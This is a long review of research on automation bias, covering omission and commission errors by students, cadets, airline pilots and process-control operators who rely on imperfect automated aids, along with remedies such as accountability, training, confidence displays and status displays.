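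On average, participants made 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, each out of six. Having a second person made no significant difference to either. If one person misses 31% of unannounced events and an equally alert partner misses them independently, both should miss the same event only about 10% of the time. The pairs missed far more than that. Social loafing may explain this, but the multiplication problems would also have kept the co-pilot from watching the gauges, and a co-pilot who did notice something had to tell the pilot in time. Sharing responsibility might also have made each person less careful, offsetting the benefit of a second observer. The experiment can't separate these possibilities.

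The "Verify" prompt had no effect either. It appeared with both correct and incorrect directives, so it didn't indicate which ones needed checking, and people could easily learn to ignore it.

Only the instructions changed anything, and only for commission errors:

| Instructions | Wrong directives followed, of six |
|---|---|
| You can check directives | 3.84 |
| You must check directives | 3.31 |
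| You must check, with an explanation of both errors | 2.59 |

Together, the explanation and the order to check cut commission errors by about a third. The explanation's share of that reduction is less certain. Skitka reports that the group given the explanation did significantly better than both other groups, but it averaged only 0.72 fewer errors than the "must check" group. With about 32 pairs or individuals in each group and standard deviations of about two errors, a difference that small could be due to chance. The difference of 1.25 errors from the group given ordinary instructions is less likely to be due to chance.

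*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), the journal version of the study, also reports that training reduced commission errors but did not change omission errors. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The two findings are compatible because training can reduce a bias without preventing it. Even the best-informed group followed 43% of the wrong directives, and knowing about omission errors did not help participants avoid them.

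The two errors may differ because a wrong directive gives the person a specific moment to check. An unannounced event gives no such signal, so the person has to scan the instruments continuously, which is much harder to do on instruction. The training was a short explanation just before the session, and the experiment does not show whether the training's benefit would last for weeks or whether practice in catching an aid's errors would work better.

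### When both readings are in plain sight

A student who followed a wrong directive might never have looked at the gauges, or might have looked and believed the aid anyway. To find out which, Skitka wrote scenarios that showed readers both the gauge readings and the aid's directive.

In one study, 70 students imagined flying a two-engine aircraft when they heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer indicated a fire in engine 1 and recommended shutting it down, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down 18 times, as the stated reliability of the computer and of the gauges varied among 50%, 80% and 90% and the nearest airport was close or far away. Skitka scored each choice as +1 for following the computer and −1 for following the gauges.

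The average was 0.01, so the students had no overall preference for the computer. Most of them followed the more reliable source, and they split roughly evenly when the two were equally reliable. The distance to the airport made no difference.

Two more scenarios, with 69 and 61 students, involved a car that might be losing oil pressure and a nuclear reactor that might be overheating. In each, either the computer or the gauges indicated that action was needed, while the other indicated that all was well. Again, the students showed no overall preference for the computer, but they tended to side with whichever source indicated a need for action. In the reactor scenario, they followed the computer in about 68% of choices when it recommended a shutdown, but in only about 31% when the gauges indicated a shutdown and the computer did not. The preference for acting was stronger when failing to act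 could release radiation. In the car scenario, students preferred to stop in a safe neighbourhood, but not in a dangerous one.

This *action bias* may explain some of the 3.92 commission errors in the flight simulation. The wrong directives called for a button press, while the instruments generally called for a different one or none. Wrong advice from a colleague or a faulty gauge could have triggered the same preference for doing something. Comparison with the unaided students can't show how many of the errors came from this preference, because those students received no directives.

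Skitka concluded that people make these errors because they fail to look for other information, not because they discount it once they have it. The scenarios show only that people can weigh a computer fairly against a gauge when they have time to think and are given each source's reliability as a percentage. Someone steering with one hand and watching four gauges might not do so. In later experiments, reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) traced commission errors to several causes, including failing to check other information, discounting it, and looking at it without taking it in.

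### Making people answerable

If people leave responsibility to the machine, making them answer for the outcome should help. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues tested this in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996) with two groups of participants, and people's own sense of being accountable was central to the result. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick followed up with an experiment on 181 participants in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Making people accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, reduced automation bias.

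The remedy also reduced omission errors, which training had not. That makes sense if people already know how to scan the instruments but need a reason to keep doing it. However, the result does not establish shared responsibility as the cause, because people who expect to justify a decision also have more reason to make an effort. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick attributed omission errors to lapses of vigilance, and commission errors to a mixture of overlooking information and believing in the aid's superior judgement. This account of commission errors gives deference a larger role than the scenario studies did.

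*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a later experiment that gave some further evidence that accountability helps. In a simulated combat task, 52 students identified targets with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but that difference disappeared among those whom the experimenters had made accountable. Accountability seems to have helped most when the aid's advice was poor.

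Accountability is easier to impose on students in an hour-long experiment than on professionals, who already answer for their work. *Automation bias*, a flight-simulator study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that accountability instructions had no significant effect.

### Who is prone to the bias?

Skitka tested whether personality traits predicted a preference for the computer and found only one weak correlation in each scenario, of about 0.26. Following the computer was associated with closed-mindedness in the aircraft scenario, discomfort with ambiguity in the car scenario, and a preference for order in the reactor scenario. No trait predicted it in more than one scenario. With so many traits tested, these correlations could easily have arisen by chance.

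Attitudes to AI may matter more. *Bias in the Loop* found that these attitudes predicted performance better than any demographic characteristic. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, while people who favoured automation accepted more wrong suggestions.

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants had ten seconds or less to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was wrong in half of the conditions. Some participants were told that their adviser had been extensively tested, others that testing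 was still under way.

On the easier trials, cadets were less than half as likely as the public to switch to a wrong answer on the AI's advice. Across all of these trials, including those on which the advice was right, cadets did so 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and background in it.

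Both figures are far below the 65% in Skitka's experiment, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. Kahn and colleagues asked for a judgement before showing the advice, so their experiment measures only how easily advice changes an answer someone has already given.

The experiment also included a control that Skitka's lacked, in which the same advice came from a human. Members of the public changed their answers on 12.1% of trials with AI advice and 11.1% with human advice. Cadets changed theirs on 6.5% and 6.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant, although differences between conditions were significant in the original survey of 9,000 adults from which the public sample came. If people defer more to computers than to humans, the effect in this task was small, and most of the switching looks like ordinary susceptibility to advice.

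Cadets responded more than the public to the description of the adviser's testing. They switched on 8.5% of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested and on 4.6% when its testing was described as incomplete, while the public barely distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of better-calibrated trust. It at least suggests that cadets paid attention to the description, though well-tested advisers were wrong as often as the others in this experiment.

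The study found similar rates of algorithm aversion, the rejection of correct advice, in cadets and the public, but this is weak evidence about whether cadets' caution affected how they treated good advice. It classed 44.4% of cadets' trials and 45.1% of the public's as aversion. Only about half of the trials carried correct advice, so these figures would mean that people rejected around nine-tenths of it. More likely, the count includes people whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change.

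Other differences between the groups make it hard to attribute the cadets' lower error rate to West Point's training. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time AI tools had become familiar. Cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly in the practice trials, while the public identified 52%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. People who can't do the task have good reason to take advice. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, which did not predict who followed wrong advice, but five practice trials are a rough measure of skill. Attitudes to AI did not predict it either, contrary to the result in *Bias in the Loop*. The military training was not randomly assigned, so the cadets may have been more careful before they arrived.

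## Pilots who missed or followed automation errors

In simulator experiments since the early 1990s, airline pilots have often missed the kinds of automation errors that students using a joystick missed, even though pilots spend years learning to read instruments and know what an engine fire looks like on them. The groups were small, and only some of the experiments included pilots who flew without the automated aid.

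### Checklists that read the instruments

When a crew works through a paper checklist for an engine problem, someone has to look at the instruments before ticking off an item. An electronic checklist can sense the state of the aircraft and show the item as complete. *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) compared a paper checklist with two electronic designs in a simulated engine emergency. Of the pilots with an electronic checklist, 75% followed its advice and shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those with a paper one.

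The paper-checklist group serves as a baseline. A quarter of these pilots made the mistake without misleading computer guidance, so the situation must have been confusing in itself. The electronic checklist can therefore account for only the other 50 percentage points of the electronic group's error rate. Even that figure is rough, because percentages this round could come from as few as four crews in each group.

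Some crews had to carry out the steps from memory. Mosier and colleagues concluded that this, too, discourages crews from gathering information. If so, the danger lies in any procedure that a crew can finish without looking at the instruments, including one that a well-drilled crew performs without a computer.

### The false engine fire

In 1980 Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry listed problems in cockpit automation (reproduced in Gawron's 2019 *Automation in Aviation*). One of their questions was when people will check whether an alarm is valid. Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues later examined this with 25 airline pilots, in the 1998 simulator study that also tested accountability instructions.

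The pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During the flight, the system that reports engine faults gave a false fire warning. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. None of the five indicators confirmed the warning.

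Every pilot who faced the warning shut down the engine, though Aviation Today reports that "virtually all" did. Afterwards, the same pilots wrote that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They already knew the standard they failed to apply, so teaching it to them again would probably have achieved little.

It is less clear that the pilots deferred to a computer. Pilots practise responding quickly to fire warnings, and ignoring a real fire could be disastrous. The students in Skitka's study, who read scenarios at their own pace, also tended to side with whichever source called for action when inaction might release radiation. A simple fire bell might have produced the same shutdowns, but the experiment with pilots didn't test this.

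In other events the automation failed without an alert, and pilots made omission errors in 55% of these cases. That rate is higher than the students' 41%, but the events were different. There was also no comparison group of unaided pilots, so some pilots might have missed the same problems while flying by hand.

The accountability instructions had no significant effect, but the researchers noticed afterwards that pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. Feeling responsible may help even if being told to be accountable doesn't. Alternatively, pilots who had checked the automation more often may have felt more responsible when they later answered the questionnaire.

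### Remembering evidence that was not there

When the researchers asked the pilots what they had seen during the false fire, 67% remembered at least one confirming sign that had never appeared. The pilots knew which signs usually accompany an engine fire and had just acted as though there was one, so they probably remembered signs they expected to see.

A pilot may sincerely but wrongly report that the other instruments agreed with a false warning. An interviewer who has only that account will conclude that the pilot had no sign of the fault and was justified in following the warning. Only a recording of the instruments could show that they disagreed.

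The false memories also raise doubts about asking people to confirm that they checked, because someone may sincerely remember a check that never happened or that gave a different result.

### When there are two pilots

An airliner has two pilots partly so that one can catch the other's mistakes. In Skitka's student experiment, adding a second person made no significant difference to either kind of error. Mosier and colleagues ran a parallel study with professional crews, published in 2001, and also found that automation bias persisted. Neither training about the bias nor prompts to verify the automation's information had any effect on the crews, although training had reduced commission errors among the students. The study also found false memories of an engine fire again.

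The crew study does not show how much a second pilot contributes because, as Skitka notes, it tested only two-person crews. The researchers had to compare them with solo pilots from earlier work, who had flown under somewhat different conditions. Skitka's student study made a fairer comparison because it tested people both alone and in pairs, but the students had not trained to work as a crew.

Besides sharing responsibility, two pilots in one cockpit see the same warning at the same moment and have learned the same procedure for it. If the first pilot treats a false fire warning as real, the second has every reason to do the same, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. A second person who read the engine instruments first, without having seen the warning, might be a better check, but the crew experiment did not test this.

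### A suggestion that arrives too early

A pilot planning a route around bad weather has more time than the engine fire allowed and can compare several options. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, studied what happens when the computer suggests a poor route. They were interested in brittleness, a system's tendency to fail in situations its designers did not anticipate.

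*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a report to NASA by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, describes the same study, in which thirty pilots took part. The planning tool came in three versions. In one, pilots sketched routes on a map and the computer worked out the details. Another also let them state constraints, such as how much turbulence to accept, and ask for a route that met them. The most automated version proposed a route before the pilot had tried anything.

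*Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (1997) reports a study of 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. An early suggestion from the computer influenced how they assessed the situation and judged the alternatives. A poor suggestion could strongly push them towards a poor decision.

These people could see the weather and the alternative routes, and planning routes was their job. If the suggestion also changed how they weighed what they saw, a failure to look cannot fully explain the result. In Skitka's scenarios, by contrast, students given both readings showed no overall preference for the computer. However, a suggestion can influence the judgement of a route more easily, because a route has many merits and faults to weigh, while a gauge reading either contradicts a directive or does not.

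Given this timing, one possible remedy is a tool that waits until the pilot has sketched a route and then offers its own for comparison. Pilots would lose some of the speed that makes the tool attractive, and in a case like the engine fire they might not have time to sketch a route first.

### Wrong information about ice

Ice can stall an aircraft's wing or its tailplane, the small wing at the back. A pilot recovers from a wing stall by lowering the nose, but a tailplane stall calls for nearly the opposite response, so an aid that gives the wrong location for the ice can be worse than no aid.

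Pilots also have limited evidence of their own about icing. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), who were developing a system to detect icing, surveyed pilots at nine regional airlines. Of the 386 who replied, 93% relied mainly on looking for ice, although they cannot see the tail. The survey also found gaps and misconceptions in their knowledge of icing. Only 6% of the 6,407 pilots who received the questionnaire returned it, so these figures may not represent the rest.

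Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, tested two versions of an icing aid on 27 commercial pilots. Nine flew without it, nine had a status display that gave the location of the ice, and nine had a command display that recommended a response. Each pilot flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator: eight with ice on the wing, eight with ice on the tailplane, and four with none. The simulator reproduced the shaking of the airframe or the controls that comes with real icing, so pilots with a display could check it against what they felt. The aid was right 70% of the time.

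Bragg and colleagues chart how often the pilots stalled:

| Information from the aid | Stalls |
|---|---|
| None (unaided group) | 30% |
| Correct | 18% |
| Wrong | 89% |

Correct information cut stalls by 12 percentage points, and wrong information raised them by 59. If these figures hold across all the icing encounters, an aid that is wrong 30% of the time would produce more stalls than no aid:

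0.70 × 18% + 0.30 × 89% ≈ 39%, compared with 30% unaided.

The aid would break even at an error rate of about 17%. The figure for Skitka's students was similar, at about 20%, but this is probably a coincidence, since one experiment counted stalls and the other counted correct button presses. Pilots might also trust an aid more or less if its reliability changed.

Not all of the 89% were necessarily missed interventions, because even a competent pilot may not have been able to prevent some of those stalls. Nearly a third of encounters ended in a stall even when no aid misled the pilot. Wrong information did the most harm in unfamiliar icing conditions, where pilots had the least experience to check it against.

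Wrong information also hurt performance more on the command display than on the status display. A pilot who is told only that there is ice on the tail still has to choose a response, and may notice while choosing that the controls feel wrong. Sarter and Schroeder preferred status displays for high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues were more willing to use commands when a pilot has to act at once, as in a stall, even if this sometimes risks a wrong action.

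### Showing how confident the aid is

A pilot who knows that an aid is right 70% of the time still does not know whether its current advice is correct. Skitka's "Verify" prompt appeared beside every directive, so it did not distinguish correct directives from incorrect ones. A display of the aid's confidence in each piece of advice can show which advice most needs checking.

In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave a decision aid for icing to two groups of 15 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other group saw the aid's continuously updated confidence level and had significantly fewer stalls. These pilots also estimated the aid's accuracy better and were more likely to reverse their first response when that response did not work.

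That last result is encouraging because a pilot who follows wrong advice and then reverses the decision has still corrected the error, as long as there is time. Most of the other experiments scored only whether people followed the advice.

But both groups had the aid, so the study does not show whether pilots with the confidence display did better than they would have without the aid. It also did not reproduce the advantage of status displays over command displays. The evidence for status displays therefore comes largely from 18 aided pilots in the earlier experiment, and designers should treat it as tentative.

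A confidence display can help only if the confidence it shows falls when the aid is wrong. In a situation its designers did not foresee, an aid may be wrong and still show high confidence, and pilots who have learned to rely on that number would have less reason to check. Evidence from other kinds of aid is mixed. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* cites a 2011 study by Lim and Dey in which showing high uncertainty reduced users' trust, and a 2022 study by Rechkemmer and Yin in which showing a confidence percentage had limited effect on reliance when users also saw the model's overall accuracy.

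### What accident reviews can count

Researchers know how many automation errors they plant in a simulator, but nobody knows how many occur on real flights. Accident reviews are a poor substitute for that count.

Gawron lists 26 accidents and incidents from 1972 to 2013 that involved automation and related cockpit problems. All but two date from 1996 or earlier, largely because the list builds on a report that a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) team published that year. The list is a set of examples, so it can't be used to judge whether such accidents became rarer after 1996.

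Two of the cases seem to involve the same mistake. The Airbus A320's autopilot could descend at a chosen angle or at a chosen rate. Near San Diego in June 1990, a pilot set a descent of 3,000 feet per minute instead of an angle of 3.0 degrees. The crew caught the mistake only after the aircraft had gone below the minimum altitude for that stage of the approach. Near Strasbourg in January 1992, a crew apparently selected 3,300 feet per minute instead of 3.3 degrees, and the aircraft crashed, killing people on board.

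The catch rate of one half in these two cases is not a reliable estimate of how often crews catch such errors. Crews who noticed the same slip within seconds probably had nothing to report, so we don't know how many there were. Collecting more accidents does not solve this, because accident records leave out the flights on which a crew corrected the error in time.

In both A320 cases, the autopilot did what the crew had set it to do. The crews failed to notice the effects of their own input, so these were monitoring failures but not responses to automation errors. Many of the other cases also began with a wrong setting or an accidental change of mode. When a Boeing 777 landed short at San Francisco in 2013, the pilot had accidentally switched off automatic speed control, and the crew did not monitor the airspeed adequately. Anyone using such cases to estimate how often pilots miss automation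 errors would first have to separate out the human errors.

A few cases fit the definition more closely. In 1996 the crew of a Fokker 100 taking off from São Paulo received a false alert that the autopilot had disconnected. The actual problem was that a thrust reverser, which redirects an engine's thrust to slow the aircraft after landing, had deployed. This counts as a missed intervention only if the crew had enough information and time to tell that the alert was wrong.

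In 1975, Barnhart and colleagues proposed a way to approach that question. After every accident, investigators would ask whether the pilot obtained the necessary information in time, evaluated it properly, understood the aircraft's true state, chose the safest action and carried it out. Flight recorders help answer the first and last questions. The other steps happen in the pilot's head, and the false engine fire suggests that investigators should not rely on the pilot's memory of them.

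### When crews did override

Accident reports also describe crews who stepped in. The crew of a Boeing 747 landing in Tahiti in 1993 recognised an automation error and acted, but too late or with too little effect to prevent an accident. The automation had begun a go-around (a climb away from the runway) and increased power. After a delay, the crew pulled the thrust levers back to idle and held them there. Two seconds before touchdown, one lever moved to nearly full power anyway, and the aircraft ran off the side of the runway.

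In November 2010, an engine on Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380, burst after take-off from Singapore and damaged many of the aircraft's systems. *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I* (Mosier, Fischer and colleagues, 2017) describes how the crew spent over 90 minutes responding to alerts from the aircraft's monitoring system. The system often directed them to repeat the same actions, even as a fuel leak was unbalancing the aircraft. The crew eventually stopped working through its alerts, worked out which systems still functioned, and landed safely.

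The automation's error here was less obvious than a false fire alarm. Each item on the list addressed a particular fault, but the system could not judge how the faults related to each other. The crew needed a long time to decide that the list as a whole was not helping them, and fortunately they had enough time. We know about their decision because an engine had exploded and investigators asked about it. Investigators would rarely question a crew who set aside bad advice on an ordinary flight.

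### Reports from crews and observers in the cockpit

Confidential incident reports cover less serious events. In those the FAA team reviewed, incorrect settings were a factor in 28% and improper use of systems in 15%. Only 6% involved a loss of mode awareness, meaning the crew did not realise what the automation was set to do. The team had expected more, and suggested the figure was low because "it is difficult to report what one is not aware of."

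The percentages therefore describe only the mistakes that crews noticed, whether in flight or later on the ground, and chose to report. If training made pilots better at recognising mode errors, reports could increase even as the errors became less common.

Observers can fill part of this gap. In a Line Operations Safety Audit, a trained observer sits in the cockpit on ordinary flights and records the crew's errors, including those that neither pilot noticed. Because the airline chooses the flights before anything has gone wrong, the audit includes uneventful flights, which accident reviews leave out, and can be used to estimate how often errors occur. However, pilots know they are being watched and may be more careful than usual. The observer also sees roughly what the crew can see and may be misled by the same false display.

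Most of the errors that observers record are the crew's own, such as a wrong altitude setting or a skipped cross-check. Leaving a wrong setting uncorrected shows a failure of monitoring, but not how the crew would respond to an error by the automation itself. Automation errors are much rarer. If one flight in 1,000 included an automation error that a pilot needed to correct, an audit of 500 flights would have about a 60% chance of including none.

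## Why people follow wrong advice: not checking, not noticing and deferring

Most experiments on wrong advice record only what people did in the end. A pilot who shuts down a healthy engine after a false fire warning may never have read the other gauges, may have read them without taking in what they showed, or may have understood them and decided that the warning was more likely to be right. In the 2000s the psychologist Dietrich Manzey and his group at the Berlin Institute of Technology began using a simulated control task that could help tell these explanations apart.

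### Three routes to the same error

The three explanations are *not checking*, *not noticing* and *deferring*, and each should leave different traces:

| Explanation | Looked at all the evidence needed? | Slowed down at the conflict? | Can report the evidence afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not checking | No | Not at evidence they skipped | Not the part they skipped |
| Not noticing | Yes | No | No, or wrongly |
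| Deferring | Yes | Probably | Yes |

The three causes also need different remedies. Quicker access to the gauges may help someone who doesn't check. Someone who opens the right gauges but doesn't notice what they show is already checking, so reminding them to check will probably achieve little. Someone who defers to the aid needs to learn when it is less reliable than the gauges.

People might also see a reading but not know what it implies. Researchers can largely rule this out by training participants well and giving the same problem to people without the aid.

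### A spacecraft with hidden readings

In the Berlin task, participants supervise the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft, which normally controls oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity automatically. Occasionally a fault occurs, such as a valve sticking open or a sensor giving false readings. An alarm comes on, an automated aid names the fault, and the participant has to order the right repair. If the order is wrong, the alarm stays on and the participant has to control the system by hand. Meanwhile, participants record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appears.

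The software hides the tank levels, flow rates and graphs that could confirm or contradict the aid's diagnosis. A mouse click reveals one of them for ten seconds, and the software logs the click. Each fault has its own symptoms, so the researchers could work out which readings a person must open to be sure of a diagnosis. In Manzey and colleagues' 2012 version, the simplest faults required two readings and harder ones three or four. The hardest required two readings and two test actions to distinguish between similar faults. A check is complete if the person does all of this before ordering a repair, though people may not need to make a complete check every time.

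The participants were engineering students who spent several hours learning to diagnose faults by hand. The experimenters then warned them that the aid was not perfectly reliable and told them to check its diagnoses.

### Errors after incomplete checks

In an experiment that Bahner, Hueper and Manzey published in 2008, 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis from an automated aid. According to Manzey and colleagues, these participants had generally checked the aid's diagnoses less than the others had.

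A companion study, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), found a much higher error rate, with 17 of 23 participants (74%) following the aid's first wrong diagnosis. About 80% of those 17 had checked incompletely, while the rest had opened everything they needed to prove the aid wrong.

The people who later followed the wrong diagnosis were already checking less before the aid made a mistake. During the first nine faults, which the aid diagnosed correctly, they opened an average of 49% of the relevant readings, while those who later caught the error opened 89%. An employer could make the same measurement without waiting for a failure. But the measurement can't show that incomplete checks caused the errors, because people who rarely check may also be less skilled or less motivated.

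The study had no unaided group, so the 74% may include people who would have got the diagnosis wrong on their own. Neither 21% nor 74% can serve as a general error rate, because the two figures differ so widely on much the same task.

### Opening everything and still missing the conflict

In the first of the two experiments by Manzey and colleagues, 14 of the 56 students worked without an aid throughout, and the other 42 had one of three versions of the aid. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly during the experiment and then got one wrong.

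Eighteen of the 42 aided students (43%) followed the aid's wrong diagnosis. Thirteen of the 14 unaided students diagnosed the same fault correctly, so the fault was not especially hard to diagnose. The aid seems to have raised the error rate by about 36 percentage points.

Only seven of the 18 had checked incompletely. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed, and each reading clearly contradicted the aid. A supervisor judging the students by a log of their clicks would have considered these 11 careful. Making everyone complete the check would have prevented at most seven of the errors.

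Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, as expected if they had noticed something odd. Those who followed the wrong diagnosis spent no longer than usual, which Manzey and colleagues took as evidence that they had looked at the readings without taking them in. The researchers likened this to inattentional blindness, in which people miss something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere.

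Viewing times are indirect evidence. The comparison covered everyone who made the error, including those who had checked incompletely. A student with complete faith in the aid might also have noticed a strange reading and dismissed it without pausing. In 1999 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick named two possible causes of commission errors, not looking for other information and discounting it, and looking without noticing would be a third.

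### What participants remembered

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, tested what such people had taken in by stopping the simulation as soon as each participant had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis. They then asked which readings the participant had opened and how the important ones related to each other. The 2012 paper also reports this experiment, as its second.

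Of 88 students, 11 followed the aid's wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not checked all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of those could not correctly recall what they had seen. The remaining student knew that the readings contradicted the aid but could not give a clear reason for following it. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall all the necessary readings.

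Three of the four who misremembered reported a normal flow of nitrogen, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but the flow had been much lower than normal. Their answers resemble those of the airline pilots who remembered signs of an engine fire that had never appeared.

Given that resemblance, a student could also have noticed the low flow, dismissed it, and then remembered it as normal because that fitted the decision. The questions came immediately, which left little time for memory to change in this way, but students who had caught the error also had more reason to remember the reading that revealed it. The four students more likely missed the low flow than deferred to the advice, but the test can't rule out deference.

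| Experiment | Followed the wrong diagnosis | After an incomplete check | After a complete check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 17 of 23 | About 80% | About 20% |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 18 of 42 | 7 | 11 |
| Reichenbach and colleagues | 11 of 88 | 6 | 5 |

The share of errors that people make despite checking everything probably depends on how much they check in general. When nearly everyone checks nearly everything, most of the remaining errors can't come from a failure to check. Participants in the study by Bahner and colleagues opened only about 60% of the relevant readings while the aid was working, whereas participants in the first 2012 experiment made over 90% of the strictly necessary checks.

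Only one of the 11 students in the memory test clearly deferred to the aid. Deference may be more common when the evidence needs more interpretation, as it did for the dispatchers who judged routes around bad weather.

### What experiencing a failure teaches

Half of the students in the memory experiment had seen the aid give one wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Two of these 44 (4.5%) followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the other 44 (20%). With only 11 errors in total, the size of the benefit is uncertain. But the experimenters had warned both groups that the aid could be wrong, so seeing it fail seems to have reduced errors more than the warning alone.

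Reichenbach and colleagues explain this by feedback. Each correct diagnosis makes people trust the aid more and check it less. Skipping a check has no bad consequence while the aid is right, so they are more likely to skip the next one. A failure has the opposite effect, and a single failure outweighs many successes. The aid's mistakes are also easier to notice because the alarm stays on after a wrong repair order, whereas missed faults in the earlier gauge experiments corrected themselves.

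Some of the evidence supports this account. Among students who worked with the aid for two hours, trust dropped sharply after an early failure and recovered slowly. Checking did not decline again as trust returned. Students who saw an early failure opened an average of 97% of the necessary readings over the session, compared with 92% for those who did not. But errors did not become more common after a longer run of correct diagnoses, although the account implies that they should have. Among students who had never seen the aid fail, six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did so after twenty.

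The kind of failure matters as well. Bahner and colleagues trained half of their participants with an aid that failed to report two of ten faults, and told them afterwards which faults they had missed. The other half trained with an aid that reported all ten, and heard only that it could fail. In the test that followed, the aid did not report the 10th and 13th faults and misdiagnosed the 14th.

| Error in the test | Trained with missed alarms | Only told of possible failures |
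|---|---|---|
| Missed the first unreported fault | 18% | 80% |
| Missed the second unreported fault | 18% | 22% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About three-quarters | About three-quarters |

The training greatly reduced omission errors at the first silent failure. Trained participants had learned that silence did not mean all was well, and they also opened more readings while no alarm was on, about 19 a minute compared with 14.

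The other group did as well as the trained group after a single silent failure. This is some of the clearest evidence for the first-failure effect. The trained group missed the same share of both faults, so the second was probably not just easier to spot. Participants who missed the first fault had probably also found out about it, because an undetected fault drove the system far out of its normal range. But the percentages come from only about ten people in each group.

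None of this protected participants from the wrong diagnosis. Most accepted it, even though the aid had already failed to report at least two faults to every participant. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by their group with the opposite training. Participants who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not monitor the system more closely when no alarm was on.

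People apparently judged the alarm and the diagnosis separately, even though the same aid supplied both. That is sensible if only one of them is unreliable, but it means training has to include failures of each function, which is difficult for failures that nobody has foreseen. Participants were trained and tested on the same day, so the experiment can't show whether the benefit lasts through months of work with an aid that is nearly always right.

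### Does more automation make failures costlier?

An aid that only identifies a fault leaves its user more to do than one that also repairs it. Researchers call this difference the *degree of automation*. Work can be divided into stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The degree is higher when a system takes over later stages or does more of the work within a stage. The psychologist Christopher Wickens and colleagues argue that a higher degree of automation helps more when the system works and hurts more when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

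The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis that statistically combined the results of 18 studies. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) defend it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. With more automation, people performed better and had a lower workload as long as the system worked. They performed worse when it failed, and were less aware of what the system was doing. These problems were most likely to appear when automation went beyond analysing information to choosing actions.

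However, the meta-analysis measured performance under failure by how well people did the task by hand after the automation had broken down. Operators usually know when an aid has stopped working but may not know when its advice is wrong, so a higher degree of automation need not affect both situations in the same way.

In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, more automation did not lead more students to follow a wrong diagnosis. One version of the aid gave only a diagnosis, another added a list of actions, and the third carried out the actions once the student confirmed them. When the students returned to manual work, those who had used the most automated version were slightly worse at controlling the oxygen than at the start, while the others had improved with practice. But the numbers misled by the wrong diagnosis were similar, at six, seven and five students out of 14 in order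 of increasing automation. This may be because all three versions gave the same diagnosis and differed only in what came after it. Groups of 14 are also too small to reveal a moderate difference.

More automation made wrong information more harmful in an experiment with a simulated robot arm, which Wickens (2021) describes in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*. Participants steered the arm by hand without help, steered it with a guidance line on the screen, or supervised an autopilot that followed the line. After six correct trials, the seventh used wrong coordinates that led the arm into a table, and the warning of nearby hazards failed too. The autopilot gave the best results when the coordinates were right and the worst when they were wrong. The guidance line helped in the first six trials and did little harm in the seventh. Participants using the line had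 to steer towards the table themselves, which gave them a reason to watch where the arm was going, while the autopilot carried on unless someone stopped it.

Better access to the evidence may reduce the harm from wrong advice. Wickens also reports an experiment in which 48 people with air traffic control experience used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. After a period of correct advice, the aid recommended a manoeuvre that would have created a conflict with another aircraft. This first failure reduced performance sharply among participants with an ordinary radar display, but much less among those who also had a side view of the aircraft's altitudes. If participants without the side view could not readily have seen the new conflict, some of their failures may not count as missed interventions.

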